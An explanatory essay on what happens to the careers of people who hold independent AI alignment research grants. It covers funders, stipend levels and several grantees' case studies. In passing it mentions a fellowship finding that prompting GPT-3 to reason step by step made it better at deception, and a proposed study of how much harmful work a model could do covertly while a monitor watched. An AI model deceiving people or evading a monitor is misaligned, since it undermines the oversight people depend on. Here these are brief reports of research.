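# What happens to people's careers after independent AI alignment research grants

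## What these grants pay for and what is supposed to follow

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and keep pursuing them as the systems become more capable. It ranges from experiments on the inner workings of language models to pure mathematics, and is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes policy and preventing misuse.

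Much of this research goes on inside AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities. Since about 2019, charitable funds have also paid individuals to do it, or learn how to do it, on their own. An independent research grant is money that a funder pays directly to a person for their own research over a fixed period. The applicant sends in a short proposal and a budget, and a grantmaker decides some weeks later. Successful applicants get a stipend, typically for three months to a year. They have no employer or manager, and often no office. The stipend ends on a date set in advance, and the grantee then needs another source of income.

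The best-documented grantees are those of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund within EA Funds, which grew out of the effective altruism movement. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, then the fund's outgoing chair, counted 34 grants in 2020 and 263 between March 2022 and March 2023. Annual spending rose from about $1.3 million to about $9.1 million, and the average grant in the later period was roughly $35,000. Both counts include grants to organizations and for work on pandemics, so the number of people the fund paid to work on alignment was smaller.

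### Research, upskilling and career transition

The fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a title and amount for most of the 327 grants made in that period. The titles show that the grants had three purposes.

Some grants paid for research. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 for a "6-month research stipend to conduct AI alignment research circuits in decision transformers", to study how a type of neural network selects actions. He already had a first result on the subject when he applied.

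An upskilling grant pays someone to learn the skills for alignment work, usually for three to twelve months. Chu Chen, for example, received $96,000 as a "1-year research stipend for upskilling in technical AI alignment research".

The stated aim of a career-transition grant is to help someone move from another field into AI safety. The grant may pay for study, research or a job search. Dan Valentine, for example, received $25,000 as a "12-month research stipend to transition career into technical alignment research".

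All three titles contain the words "research stipend", so a grant's label is a poor guide to what its holder did. Some grants also had several purposes. Brian Porter's $60,000, for example, paid for a year of independent research and upskilling so that he could move from academic philosophy to alignment. The distinction still matters when counting results, because someone with a research grant should have some research to show at the end, while someone with an upskilling grant may have spent the money exactly as agreed and produced nothing that others can see.

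### The 70% rule

How much pay a grantee gives up depends on how the funder sets the stipend. LTFF managers commonly aimed for about 70% of what the person would earn for similar work in industry, especially for new and unproven applicants. Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, described the procedure in an appendix to the report by Bergal and colleagues. The manager estimated the industry salary where the grantee would work, took 70% of it, and compared the result with the applicant's request. The manager granted the requested sum if the two were close and otherwise considered an adjustment, but was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. This helps explain how the same list could include twelve-month grants of $25,000 and $96,000.

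Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, reasoned in the same report that much lower pay would send talented people to industry. He thought paying the full industry rate would attract applicants who wanted a salary with little supervision and few visible results.

Under the 70% rule, someone who could earn $150,000 a year as an engineer would receive $52,500 for six months of alignment work, instead of $75,000. The gap is wider in practice because a grant comes without health insurance, office space or administrative support. Habryka estimated that self-employed people need 20–40% more than employees to cover such costs. If the stipend makes no allowance for them, a grant set at 70% of a salary is worth about 50–58% of that salary to the grantee.

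Some grantees give up even more. Parikh wrote that some could earn more than $400,000 a year for similar research at AI companies, so six months on a grant can be an expensive risk for them. A new graduate without a job offer may give up no salary at all, and the grant may be the best-paid work available. What counts as a grant "paying off" therefore depends on what the grantee gave up.

### What may come next

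When the stipend ends, a grantee may go on to any of the following:

- a job at an AI company (a "lab", in the field's usage), on a team that works on alignment or safety
- a job at a nonprofit
- a post at a government institute
- a PhD or another degree
- a fellowship, meaning a selective program of weeks or months with a mentor, a cohort and a stipend, of which MATS is a large example
- another grant
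- a new organization of the grantee's own
- the old profession
- work on AI capabilities, that is, on making AI systems more powerful

Funders' own pages give examples of several of these routes. The page for Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* includes three. Alexandra Souly went from software engineering at Microsoft to a master's degree and then to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Bryce Cai began a period of career transition, interned at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and then took a full-time post there. Cecil Abungu spent a year on AI governance research and later began a PhD at Cambridge, supported by a second grant. Manifund, a platform on which individuals called regrantors give away donors' money, describes a similar case in *Regranting in 2026*. A $7,200 grant paid for five weeks of Robert Long's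 research on AI consciousness when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs, and a year later he founded Eleos AI, an organization that works on that subject. The funders chose these people as success stories, so their cases show that the routes exist but not how many grantees take them.

The steps also happen in sequence, so the results of any count depend on when it is taken. Bloom received his LTFF grant in February 2023. That July he received another $25,000 through Manifund for six more months of research, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. A survey in autumn 2023 would have counted him as an independent researcher living on a second grant.

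Results can vary widely depending on which of these steps an evaluator counts as success. The usual measure is a placement rate, the share of former grantees who hold a relevant position at a stated date. Among ten hypothetical former grantees, two work on safety at labs or nonprofits, two have started PhDs, two live on another grant, one works on capabilities at a lab, and three have gone back to their old jobs. The placement rate is 20% if only safety jobs count, 40% after adding the PhDs, 60% after adding the renewed grants, and 70% if the capabilities job also counts.

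Funders disagree about PhDs. Coefficient Giving pays for graduate study. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* generally exclude it because BlueDot thinks a degree is not the most direct route to useful work for most people. EA Funds, announcing a new fund in August 2026, mentioned a PhD as one of the "safer options" applicants may have to choose when money arrives too late.

Receiving another grant is just as ambiguous, since it may mean that the first one produced good work or that the grantee could not find a job. Thomas Larsen, who assessed Bloom's application for the LTFF, encouraged him to apply to AI safety organizations as well, because Larsen thought people generally get more done there than alone. He expected Bloom would probably not get one of those few jobs, and in that case he was glad to fund independent research. Grantees could not rely on getting another grant, either.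 When money grew scarcer at the end of 2022, the fund raised its standard for approval, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of its grants from earlier that year would not have met the new one.

Some grants paid for people to test whether alignment work suited them, so a grant could succeed even if the recipient returned to their old profession. One of the LTFF's smallest grants, $1,000 for three months of upskilling, was meant as such a test. The fund officially describes the purpose of its upskilling grants more broadly, as helping people learn more about issues like alignment, change career, or both. Nearly every grantee who studied has met that standard, so it is useless for telling good grants from bad ones.

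Capabilities work poses the opposite problem, because a grantee may be happy to use skills the grant paid for to get a well-paid capabilities job at a famous lab, while a donor who gave money to reduce the dangers of AI could reasonably prefer that the person had returned to a job outside the field. Any figure for "jobs at AI labs" that does not separate capabilities work from alignment work hides this difference.

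### Who makes such grants in late 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is closing. Its managers announced the decision in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. They had other work that seemed more valuable, and other funders had set up large programs, some of them for career transitions. Some kinds of grants, including those to individuals, could also cause legal complications for the charity that housed the fund. According to EA Funds, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million.

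Several other funders accept applications from individuals. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still listed its career program as open on its *Apply for Funding* page in late 2026. BlueDot Impact, which began by teaching AI safety courses, offers Career Transition Grants and a smaller scheme, Rapid Grants. The LTFF's successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. Manifund was raising money in 2026 for that year's regranting round. The newest option is Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka launched in 2026, where several funders consider the same pool of applications and split the cost of the projects they like. The LTFF's former managers are to direct up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through the platform's first round.

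| Funder | Size of grant | Application | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | No stated range | Always open; proposal of at most 250 words; answer usually within six weeks | Covers degrees, independent study and unpaid internships; grantees must report other income |
| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | Always open; about 45 minutes; answer in about two weeks | Full-time work, weekly progress updates, regular check-ins |
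| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 15 minutes; answer in about five days | May cover time and living costs |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | Always open | For early-stage projects, by individuals or organizations |
| Manifund | Each regrantor decides | Open platform | Recipient, sum and the regrantor's reasons are all public |
| *Lightcone Commons* | Participating funders decide | Always open, with a round about every three months | Individuals are eligible |

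Some funders do not pay individuals directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the larger ones, can recommend grants only to registered charities and companies.

Even the funders that pay individuals spend little on them by the standards of the field. Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* puts the program's total for 2022 to 2024 at $6,725,013, which covers biosecurity and other global risks as well as AI. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the same foundation gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 alone. The Transformative AI Fund may not change this much. EA Funds argued when it launched the fund that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people, including upskilling grants, but too few ways to start organizations. Individuals can apply, but the fund is not mainly meant for people who want six months to study.

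BlueDot Impact has moved furthest from the old model of paying researchers a stipend and leaving them alone. Its grantees report every week on what they produced and learned, and meet a contact person who may press them to change or narrow the plan. The agreement still rules out any employment or contractor relationship with BlueDot. A grantee who finds a full-time job must tell BlueDot and return any unspent money, so the funder evidently regards a job as one good reason for a grant to end early.

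By November 2026 BlueDot Impact had awarded 84 of these grants, worth $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each. That is already most of what Open Philanthropy's program recommended in three years. But according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, BlueDot Impact made its first grants only in 2026, and few recipients can have settled into what they do next. Evidence about later careers therefore comes mainly from people who held the older kind of grant, which came with less supervision and from a fund that is now closing.

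## The case that a grant leads into a career

People who want to move into alignment work need something relevant to show an employer, but a full-time job leaves them little time to produce it. Defenders of individual grants think a few months' pay can solve this problem. BlueDot Impact tells applicants they might use its money to "build evidence that you can contribute at a higher level" or to "test an uncertain but potentially high-impact career path".

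These are separate arguments for the same grant. A grant meant to build evidence has worked when somebody offers the grantee a job, while a grant meant as a test can succeed without a job offer if the grantee learned something they would otherwise have found out later, after giving up more.

### From paid time to a job offer

The argument about evidence has five steps. A grant gives a person paid time to study, and studying lets them produce work that others can see. Because of that work, someone in the field backs them through mentorship, a fellowship or a reference. That backing leads to an interview, and the interview leads to a job offer.

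A grant gives people much more time to study than they would have alongside a full-time job. One of the hypothetical applicants Coefficient Giving says it would fund is a recent physics PhD who wants six months for a self-guided machine learning curriculum and some projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Working four days a week, that person would put in about 100 days. Someone who kept a full-time job and studied one day each weekend would need two years to put in the same number.

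A stranger cannot easily judge how well someone has studied, so the grantee also needs work to show, such as a paper, a piece of software or a reproduction of a published experiment. Liam Carroll, a mathematics graduate, did independent research with money from Lightspeed Grants, another funder of small projects, and co-authored papers on how language models develop in stages during training. He then joined Gradient Institute, an Australian research nonprofit. His staff profile there presents the grant period and its papers as part of his professional background.

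Someone then has to notice the work. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, says readers are more likely to find jobs through people than through job boards. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) collected advice from people she met, mostly at a conference in Oxford that September. She summarized it as "Do things. Ideally with other people," reasoning that newcomers need to correct their views quickly and that other people help with that.

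BlueDot Impact has built this advice into its grants. In spring 2026 it asked applicants to plan a period of conversations, short projects and applications, not "six months alone with a laptop", and offered to introduce grantees to people in the field. A grantee who follows that plan starts looking for backing in the first weeks instead of waiting until they have finished a paper.

The same engineering guide tells readers to expect about a year of study and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. Many grants are shorter than that, so a grantee with six months' money may need savings, a fellowship or another grant to cover the rest of the year.

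Each of the five steps can be plausible and the whole chain still unlikely. To use invented numbers, if each step succeeds 70% of the time, only 17% of grantees end up with an offer. But a grant also pays for time to try again. If everyone could try each step twice at the same odds, each step would succeed 91% of the time and 62% of grantees would get an offer. That second figure is too high, because people who have failed once are more likely than others to fail again. Still, I think the chance to try again is the best reason to expect a grant to help, both for people whose first plan was wrong and for those whose first application failed.

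Funders do not have to believe that most grantees will succeed. EA Funds expects most of the early-stage grants from its new Transformative AI Fund to return little or nothing, and a few great successes to make up for the rest. That may be a sound bet for a donor whose money goes to hundreds of projects, but a grantee has only one career and gets no income from another grantee's success.

### A trial that can end in leaving

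Most people who consider alignment research have never done any, so they can't easily tell whether they would be good at it or enjoy it. Funders are willing to pay for them to find out. Coefficient Giving's other hypothetical applicants include a management consultant who wants three months to explore how to use their skills, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to do the same. According to BlueDot's *Grants* page, applicants don't need a fixed career plan, only a promising direction, a way to test it, and some useful work or learning along the way.

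The case for such trials is that they are cheap compared with the alternatives. The engineer on 70% pay in the earlier example gives up $22,500 over six months, and the funder spends $52,500. If the work doesn't suit them, they can go back to engineering with most of their career ahead of them. Without the trial, they might have started a PhD or taken a post that someone better suited would have filled.

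Some trials cost far less. By November 2026, BlueDot had awarded 1,359 Rapid Grants totaling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. Many paid for projects and events, so not all were career trials, but a few thousand dollars can be enough for someone to try a small research project before quitting their job.

If staying in the field and leaving it both count as success, no result can count against the grant. The argument therefore depends on some sign that the trial changed what the person knew. BlueDot asks applicants to set out in advance the outputs, tests and decision points they expect, and asks grantees to report at the end on what they learned and how their plans changed. Someone who leaves because they missed a milestone they had set themselves has learned something from the grant, but that is harder to say of someone who leaves because the money ran out.

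A few months may also be too short. *How I made my career choices* describes about a year and a half in which an alignment researcher tested different kinds of work through a PhD, fellowships and research posts. The researcher found the process "a bit bumpy" but very valuable. Much of what they learned was about working conditions. During two fellowships, they learned that they burned out easily and needed a sustainable pace, which would have been hard to discover by reading about research topics.

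### Jay Bailey's path

Jay Bailey, an Australian software engineer, described his whole route from a grant into a career in two forum posts written about a year apart, *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* and *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. His case is useful because he recorded his mistakes in as much detail as his successes.

Bailey had a computer science degree from a university that he said ranked around 1,000th, and 3.5 years of software experience, including 18 months at Amazon. His only machine learning training was half of an online course. When he applied to the LTFF, he proposed three amounts, 50%, 75% and 100% of his pay as a contractor, and told the fund he might not accept the lowest. The fund chose 75% and added money for tutoring and computing. It listed the grant at $79,120 in June 2022.

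The grant paid for study. Bailey planned about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, with weeks ranging from 15 to 30. In five months he finished a first course in linear algebra, reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms (methods by which a program learns from rewards), and built a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. He hired tutors, who sped him up quite a bit. He also showed his study plan to people at labs where he hoped to work, and found that he could skip much of the mathematics he had meant to learn first.

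Bailey's most valuable decision was to abandon part of his plan. He had intended to go deeper into reinforcement learning, but switched to transformers because he could see that the field was turning to language models. The switch was easy because he had left one subject in his proposal open. He thought he probably would not have got into SERI MATS, then the name of the MATS fellowship, if he had been unable to switch.

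Bailey's LTFF grant got him to the point where a research program, SERI MATS, would accept him. An early part of the program overlapped with the grant and paid its own stipend, so he still owed the LTFF six to eight weeks of study when he left for two months in Berkeley. He wrote that all the research he had done by then was in SERI MATS.

Berkeley disappointed Bailey in some ways. He later thought he had made getting into SERI MATS his goal, when he should have had a research question in mind. He had applied to a wide range of mentors, and two accepted him. Beth Barnes worked on evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, and Owain Evans worked on aligning language models. Bailey chose Evans because he doubted that governments or labs would act on the results of evaluations.

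Evans's projects were not ready when the fellows arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another fellow found that GPT-3 became better at deception if they prompted it to reason step by step. They did the work and wrote it up in a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish because he feared it would help others make models more capable. This work had excited Bailey most, and he couldn't show it to an employer. On the standard account of how a grant leads to a job, that should have been a serious setback.

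Bailey did leave with a collaborator, Joseph Bloom, whom he met at a shared office that SERI MATS encouraged fellows to visit. He accepted six months' funding to work with Bloom on interpretability. Meanwhile he applied to SERI MATS again, this time to study interpretability under Neel Nanda. Applicants had to complete a two-week research sprint in pairs. Bailey's partner did most of the work in the first week and then proposed that they continue separately. Bailey gave up a couple of days later.

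Bailey learned that interpretability did not suit him just after he had accepted funding to do it. The daily work felt like drudgery, and once he had tried the obvious things, he struggled to think of what to try next. He stayed on the project but took over engineering tasks that Bloom would otherwise have done. Bailey explained the logic with rough numbers. If Bloom can do five times as much research as Bailey in an hour, and twice as much engineering, then an hour of Bailey's engineering saves Bloom half an hour. In that time, Bloom can do two and a half times the research Bailey would have done in the full hour.

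When a reader asked what he meant by "not suited", Bailey answered that he might well become adequate at interpretability in time, with good mentors and an organization around him, but that other people would get there faster. He needed that kind of setting to finish work that did not excite him. This makes independent grants less reliable as tests of fit, because a person who spends six months working alone is testing both the subject and the isolation, and someone who only needed colleagues may give up on alignment.

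Near the end of 2023, Bailey applied for jobs in evaluations, the work he had passed over in Berkeley. He got much further with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, than with other employers that year, but Apollo rejected him. The UK government's AI task force, which later became the AI Security Institute, then hired him. He had applied on the basis of his engineering skills, which he had before any grant, and his experience with language models, which he had gained through both the grant and the fellowship.

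Timing mattered at least as much. Bailey had turned away from evaluations two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the following months, labs committed to testing their models for dangers, and the British government organized an international summit on AI safety and promised £100 million for the task force. The task force, which eventually hired Bailey, did not exist when the LTFF made its grant. Bloom and Alexandra Souly later worked at the institute that grew out of the task force, so a single new employer accounts for three of the success stories so far.

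The process took about 18 months. The LTFF grant covered only part of it, and Bailey also needed the SERI MATS stipend and the money for the interpretability project.

His case is good evidence that the route exists, even for someone with no research degree and no famous university behind him. It is also decent evidence of how the route works, since he could say what he knew before the grant, what he learned during it and which decision got him into the fellowship. His case is no better than the funders' success stories as evidence of how often the route works, because one grantee could have written these posts whether 5% or 80% of the LTFF's upskilling grantees had found jobs in the field.

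More stories of this kind would not fix the problem, because people with good news have more reason to write. Bailey, for example, wrote his first post days after his invitation to Berkeley, and his second after the task force had hired him. Suppose 10 of 100 grantees find jobs and 5 of those 10 publish an account, while only 3 of the other 90 do. A reader who finds all eight accounts will see a success rate of 63%, when the true rate is 10%.

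### Plans that changed on the way

Bryce Cai's Coefficient Giving grant led to his job at SecureBio. He had planned to spend three to six months on introductory projects in interpretability and related subjects, but dropped that plan altogether when SecureBio offered him an internship. Cai had previously co-founded a startup that made computational biology tools easier to use, and at SecureBio he built a test of how well AI agents can use such tools to design proteins. The planned study seems to have mattered less for him than having his living costs covered while he explored his options, and finding an employer that wanted skills he already had.

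It can be hard to tell how much the grant contributed in such cases. Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer, had a grant from the same program for four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree in data science at Harvard. He then spent about two years as a data scientist at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development, and now works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An employer reading his CV in 2023 would have seen a Harvard degree and research experience at Stanford, and might not have considered the grant at all.

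Sean Peters did AI safety research on the side while he led the software team at Vow, an Australian company that makes cultivated meat. He applied a method from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to offensive cybersecurity. The method measures a model's "time horizon," the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Peters published the study on his own website in July 2025, about two months before his first grant.

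Joel Becker, who worked at METR and also gave out money as a Manifund regrantor, asked Peters to apply for funding. According to Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Becker's colleagues were more excited by Peters's work than by any other outsider's work building on METR's methods. Becker thought Peters was working only about a day and a half a week because he lacked money. Becker granted the full $32,000 Peters requested, enough for three months at four days a week.

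Peters had therefore produced visible work and won someone's backing in his spare time, and the grant let him do more of what had already impressed people. BlueDot selects similarly, looking for "concrete recent action" as well as an intention to enter the field. Selecting people this way makes grantees more likely to succeed, but it also makes it harder to tell whether they would have succeeded without the grant.

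Peters also changed his plans. He had proposed to measure how much harmful work a model could do in secret while a monitor watched it. Six weeks after he started, he reported in *Evaluating Model Attack Selection and Offensive Cyber Horizons* that he had dropped this because the scope was too large. He had moved to a related question and begun supervising Jack Payne, a recent graduate, who was extending the cybersecurity study. He listed working alone among the risks, since fewer people challenged his ideas and he might be slow to correct his direction. Becker gave another $41,000.

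Payne's extension of the cybersecurity study, which added ten security professionals for human comparison, came out in April 2026. Peters shelved his own new line of research. He had told Manifund that if the transition failed, he would look for a safety-related software job, or leave the field if he couldn't find one. Instead he founded Lyptus Research, a nonprofit research group in Sydney that was growing to three people. Payne, the first author of the published study, joined its staff. A count of grantees' outcomes would include Peters but not Payne, though the same two grants helped both enter the field.

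Peters still lacked a secure income. Lyptus Research wrote "We are out of money" in *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, its request for two months of bridge funding. The $100,000 budget included $20,000 in back pay for Peters for February to mid-April. Becker thought it a shame that Peters had used personal funds to finish the study. He recommended funding the full request, then put in a further $50,000, the last of his regranting budget, and began asking other funders to take over.

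## The case that a grant leaves people stranded

Sean Peters was short of money after two grants and a published study. This would not surprise critics of individual grants, who think a grant pays for some months of work and leaves the grantee no closer to a job than before.

The objection applies even to hardworking, talented grantees. They get a stipend, but they have to find for themselves the supervision and colleagues that a junior employee at a research organization gets with the job. If they can't, a second year of funding adds a year to their CV but little that an employer can check.

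### What comes with a job

The lack of a manager may be a grantee's biggest disadvantage. Alignment organizations have few senior people, each of whom can supervise only a handful of juniors, so they prefer candidates who need little help. The best sign of that is a recommendation from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate. A grantee's funder can rarely give one, because the funder has read a short proposal and perhaps a final report but has not watched the grantee deal with a failed experiment.

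References help people win grants, too. The LTFF awarded $167,480 to four people for a project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems, according to the report by Bergal and colleagues. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, found their ideas reasonable but not amazing, and noted that none of the four had an established research record. Strong references from the researchers Colin Burns and John Wentworth made him much keener. The four had begun the project at SERI MATS, where Wentworth was a mentor. Someone who had spent the same months studying at home would have struggled to get such references.

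A grantee also lacks a title that outsiders recognize. Critics often compare independent research with a PhD. Someone who finishes a mediocre PhD still has a doctorate, while someone who does mediocre independent research for as long has only the papers and code they produced. If there are few of those, the years are hard to explain to employers. This is a prediction about how employers will think, and it needs to be checked against what they do.

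Grantees themselves have complained about the lack of feedback. One independent researcher in London, after nine months of building skills and a few more months of research, had nearly got jobs at Google DeepMind and the alignment startup Conjecture. Working alone had been a good way to learn some skills, because the researcher had to build every tool from scratch. But ideas took a long time to test, and nobody more experienced was there to advise whether to persist or try something else. Such delays limit how many ideas a grantee can try before the money runs out. If a grantee takes two months to see a problem that a colleague would have pointed out to an employee within two weeks, a six-month grant has room for three bad ideas, while the employee could get through about thirteen in the same time.

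Some of what grantees learn is also useful to very few employers. Thousands of companies will pay for someone who can train and debug a neural network, but familiarity with the alignment literature matters only to a small number of organizations that each hire a few people a year. How much this harms a career depends on the person. One machine learning specialist felt that full-time alignment work had hurt both their income and their career prospects. They thought they could return to mainstream machine learning, but they stayed in alignment out of a sense of duty.

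When the money ends, the easiest next step is usually another application. John Wentworth wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that his grant applications took about a day each and that he usually heard back in about a month. The LTFF approved 37.4% of the applications it received between January 2022 and April 2023, a much higher rate than a newcomer could expect at a well-known lab. Even a good fellowship could lead to another grant. Caleb Parikh wrote in the fund's report that SERI MATS offered fewer natural routes into a managed position than an internship would, and that many of its fellows had gone on to LTFF grants for independent projects.

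Grantees can't count on a run of grants. Someone with an even chance of each renewal would have a one-in-eight chance of getting three in a row. In mid-2023 the LTFF was so unsure of its income that it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard. One forum commenter advised against quitting a job for a year of funding from Open Philanthropy, because moving into the field usually takes longer. The commenter suggested asking for two or three years if possible.

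### A four-year attempt

In March 2020 a programmer who writes as rmoehn announced on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, that he was giving up on becoming an alignment researcher. His post, *I'm leaving AI alignment*, describes the four years he spent trying, including nine months with funding.

He had a bachelor's degree in computer science, with very good grades, and lived in Kagoshima in southern Japan. From April 2016 he spent a year as a research student at the local university, where he ran experiments on interrupting programs that learn from rewards. He spent a lot of that year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organization. He then worked part-time and wrote software that he hoped would impress particular employers. One project was for BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risks. Ought, another nonprofit, turned him down for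 a job, but he improved one of its programs anyway.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano then funded rmoehn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. rmoehn settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance. He wrote a program based on one of the field's theoretical proposals, drew up 23 possible research projects, chose one, and studied the basics of machine learning for the third time. Christiano did not continue the funding, and both the LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund rejected him. AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out research projects, had accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and picked his proposal for one of the teams, but he could not find the money to live on during the camp.

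rmoehn blamed nobody but himself. People had treated him well, he wrote, but his results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to keep paying, and he had not built strong relationships with anyone who could have convinced the fund managers of his potential. Living far from the centers of research made this harder. He did not want to move, for family reasons, and he had missed the best chances to meet researchers at summer schools and conferences. He had also dawdled, and got that under control only as the money ran out.

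He drew a diagram of how these problems reinforced one another. A researcher needs money to buy time, time to produce results and get to know people, and results and relationships to get more money. Someone who has none of these has no obvious way to start. A grant is one way, but it has to last until the researcher's results and relationships are good enough to get another, and nine months was not long enough for him.

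His view of what he should have done changed over the following year. Two weeks after the post, he added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably trying to produce results and get hired from the start. He thought that if he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning, he would have produced results much faster once he had funding. In December 2020 he was less sure, and thought projects might have been fine if he had done them all in one area, so that each built on the last. He also thought he might have done better in programming language theory, which already interested him, than in machine learning, which he had chosen because it seemed most relevant.

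When asked what would have helped, he described a mentor with time for a weekly video call and patience for "a bungling young person". He still did not know how to find one. He later added that such a mentor should have noticed that he lacked the foundations and told him to study whatever he enjoyed for a year or two.

Another reader suggested that rmoehn could have worked as a machine learning engineer at an ordinary company for a year or two and then applied to safety teams. He agreed and could not remember why he had dismissed the idea. After quitting alignment, he considered spending three months improving his machine learning skills and trying this route. But the pandemic had begun and he did not want to risk going without income, so he took a software engineering job as soon as he could.

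The account supports some of the critics' claims better than others. rmoehn had nobody to vouch for him and too little guidance, and he thought both had hurt him. But he had been failing to get hired for more than two years before anyone funded him, so the funding did not put him in that position. The four years did not shut him out of his old profession either. He mainly lost income and whatever he would have achieved in software during that time. He did not think the years had been wasted, and late in 2020 he came back to coordinate applications for another AI Safety Camp.

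rmoehn was also at a disadvantage because SERI MATS did not exist in 2019. Jay Bailey, who like him came to alignment from software without a research degree, spent his grant on study, which got him into SERI MATS. Parikh recalled that when the program was founded, junior researchers often found mentors only by sending cold emails or meeting people at conferences.

### Too few places to go

Others blame the job market. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost one of its largest sources of donations. In the following months, a researcher at the alignment nonprofit FAR AI argued that independent research had become the default for people who wanted to stay in the field but could not get a full-time job, because training programs were producing far more junior people than organizations could hire. Only experienced researchers could found and lead new organizations,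 and the researcher doubted that many juniors would become experienced by working alone. The researcher knew of no other field that left its beginners without structure or supervision.

One person replied that Einstein had done his most famous work in such conditions, and that a field without settled methods may suit loners better than a mature field does. Another saw nothing wrong with jobs being competitive, and said that money for independent research was still much easier to get in alignment than in most other subjects. Many PhD programs accept fewer than 10% of applicants. The same person worried that without independent funding, people would join AI companies even when that was not their best option, and guessed that the strongest junior researchers could lead teams after a year or two of independent work.

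The comparison with PhD programs doesn't really address the FAR AI researcher's worry, which was more about where people go when their funding ends than about how they get it. A successful PhD applicant usually has a supervisor and several years of income ahead, while a successful grant applicant may have six months of income and no supervisor or colleagues.

Still, a shortage of jobs leaves people stranded whether or not they take a grant. A grant also takes them away from other work for a time, and sometimes gives them the means to create jobs. The LTFF paid Marius Hobbhahn $30,103 in February 2022 for AI safety research. He later co-founded Apollo Research, and then argued that the field needed more organizations because the existing ones were growing too slowly to use the available talent. Few grantees can do what he did, but those who can may create jobs for several others.

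People were still complaining about the shortage of jobs in 2026. *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026) is a forum discussion about the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours and why strong candidates struggle to find roles. One participant, Nick Laing, thought that telling people the world needs them to work on AI was hard to reconcile with having too few jobs for even half the good candidates. A field can have plenty of neglected problems and still lack managers for the people who want to solve them. Laing asked whether, in that case, creating more jobs should come before recruiting more people.

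Members of the effective altruism movement had been arguing for years about people who get stuck in this way. An unkind name for them, "bycatch", comes from *Don't Be Bycatch* (2021), which compares them to small fish caught in nets meant for bigger ones. The post describes someone who believes in the movement's ideas, writes posts that get no response, applies unsuccessfully for jobs and grants, and comes to feel inadequate. It recommends aiming for twenty years of solid growth and starting with small, concrete projects.

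Many readers found this comforting, but some doubted that individuals could solve the problem alone. One wanted mentors to steer newcomers toward valuable work. Another went through the advice point by point and objected that small projects, blog posts and grant applications were what had got people stuck.

A later series of posts, beginning with *Announcing: On Underutilization*, replaced "bycatch" with the more neutral "underutilization" after a reader called the earlier word insulting and harmful to people's career prospects. The new term means that many people who are keen on a field cannot do effective work in it as soon as they had hoped. The writer compared this with unemployment. Official unemployment figures normally leave out people who have not looked for a job in the past four weeks, and adding everyone who has given up or works less than they want can double the rate. A count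 of people looking for alignment work would likewise have missed rmoehn once he stopped applying.

A commenter on that first post described spending no more than 20 minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF. At least 14 were doing clearly relevant work, and the commenter could not find out what the other four were doing in that time. The commenter had thought such grantees would be especially likely to get stuck, and became moderately less worried about them. Someone else replied that LTFF grantees are especially unlikely to get stuck, because they are the most persistent and accomplished applicants.

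That reply is fair. The LTFF rejected rmoehn, so he could not have appeared on the commenter's list, though he is the sort of person the debate is about. "Relevant" work can also include work funded by another grant, which is the situation the critics describe. The check is some evidence that grantees do not simply leave the field, but it does not show that they found secure jobs there.

### Apply for jobs first

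Larsen took a position between the two camps when he advised Joseph Bloom to try for a more productive job at a safety organization and treat the grant as a fallback. Larsen thought Bloom was promising but doubted that any such organization would hire him.

A reference had ranked Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course in engineering for alignment research. If a candidate that strong was likely to be rejected by every safety organization, advice to "get a job instead" would not have helped the average grantee much, and a funder who refused to support independent work would have lost good people.

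Following the advice also takes time. rmoehn found that a job application could take him up to a week and badly distracted him from research. At that rate, ten applications would take ten of the 26 weeks in a six-month grant. Larsen's order makes the most sense for people who apply before the grant begins, while they still have another income.

Bloom had already lived on one grant by then. In *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio* (2023), an interview by his brother, he described studying computational biology and statistics, then working for two years at a startup that made tools for studying proteins. In mid-2022 he read a deeply pessimistic essay about AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. A few months later he quit his job to study, funded by an FTX regranting program. He spent two or three months testing his fit for both biosecurity and AI safety before choosing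 AI.

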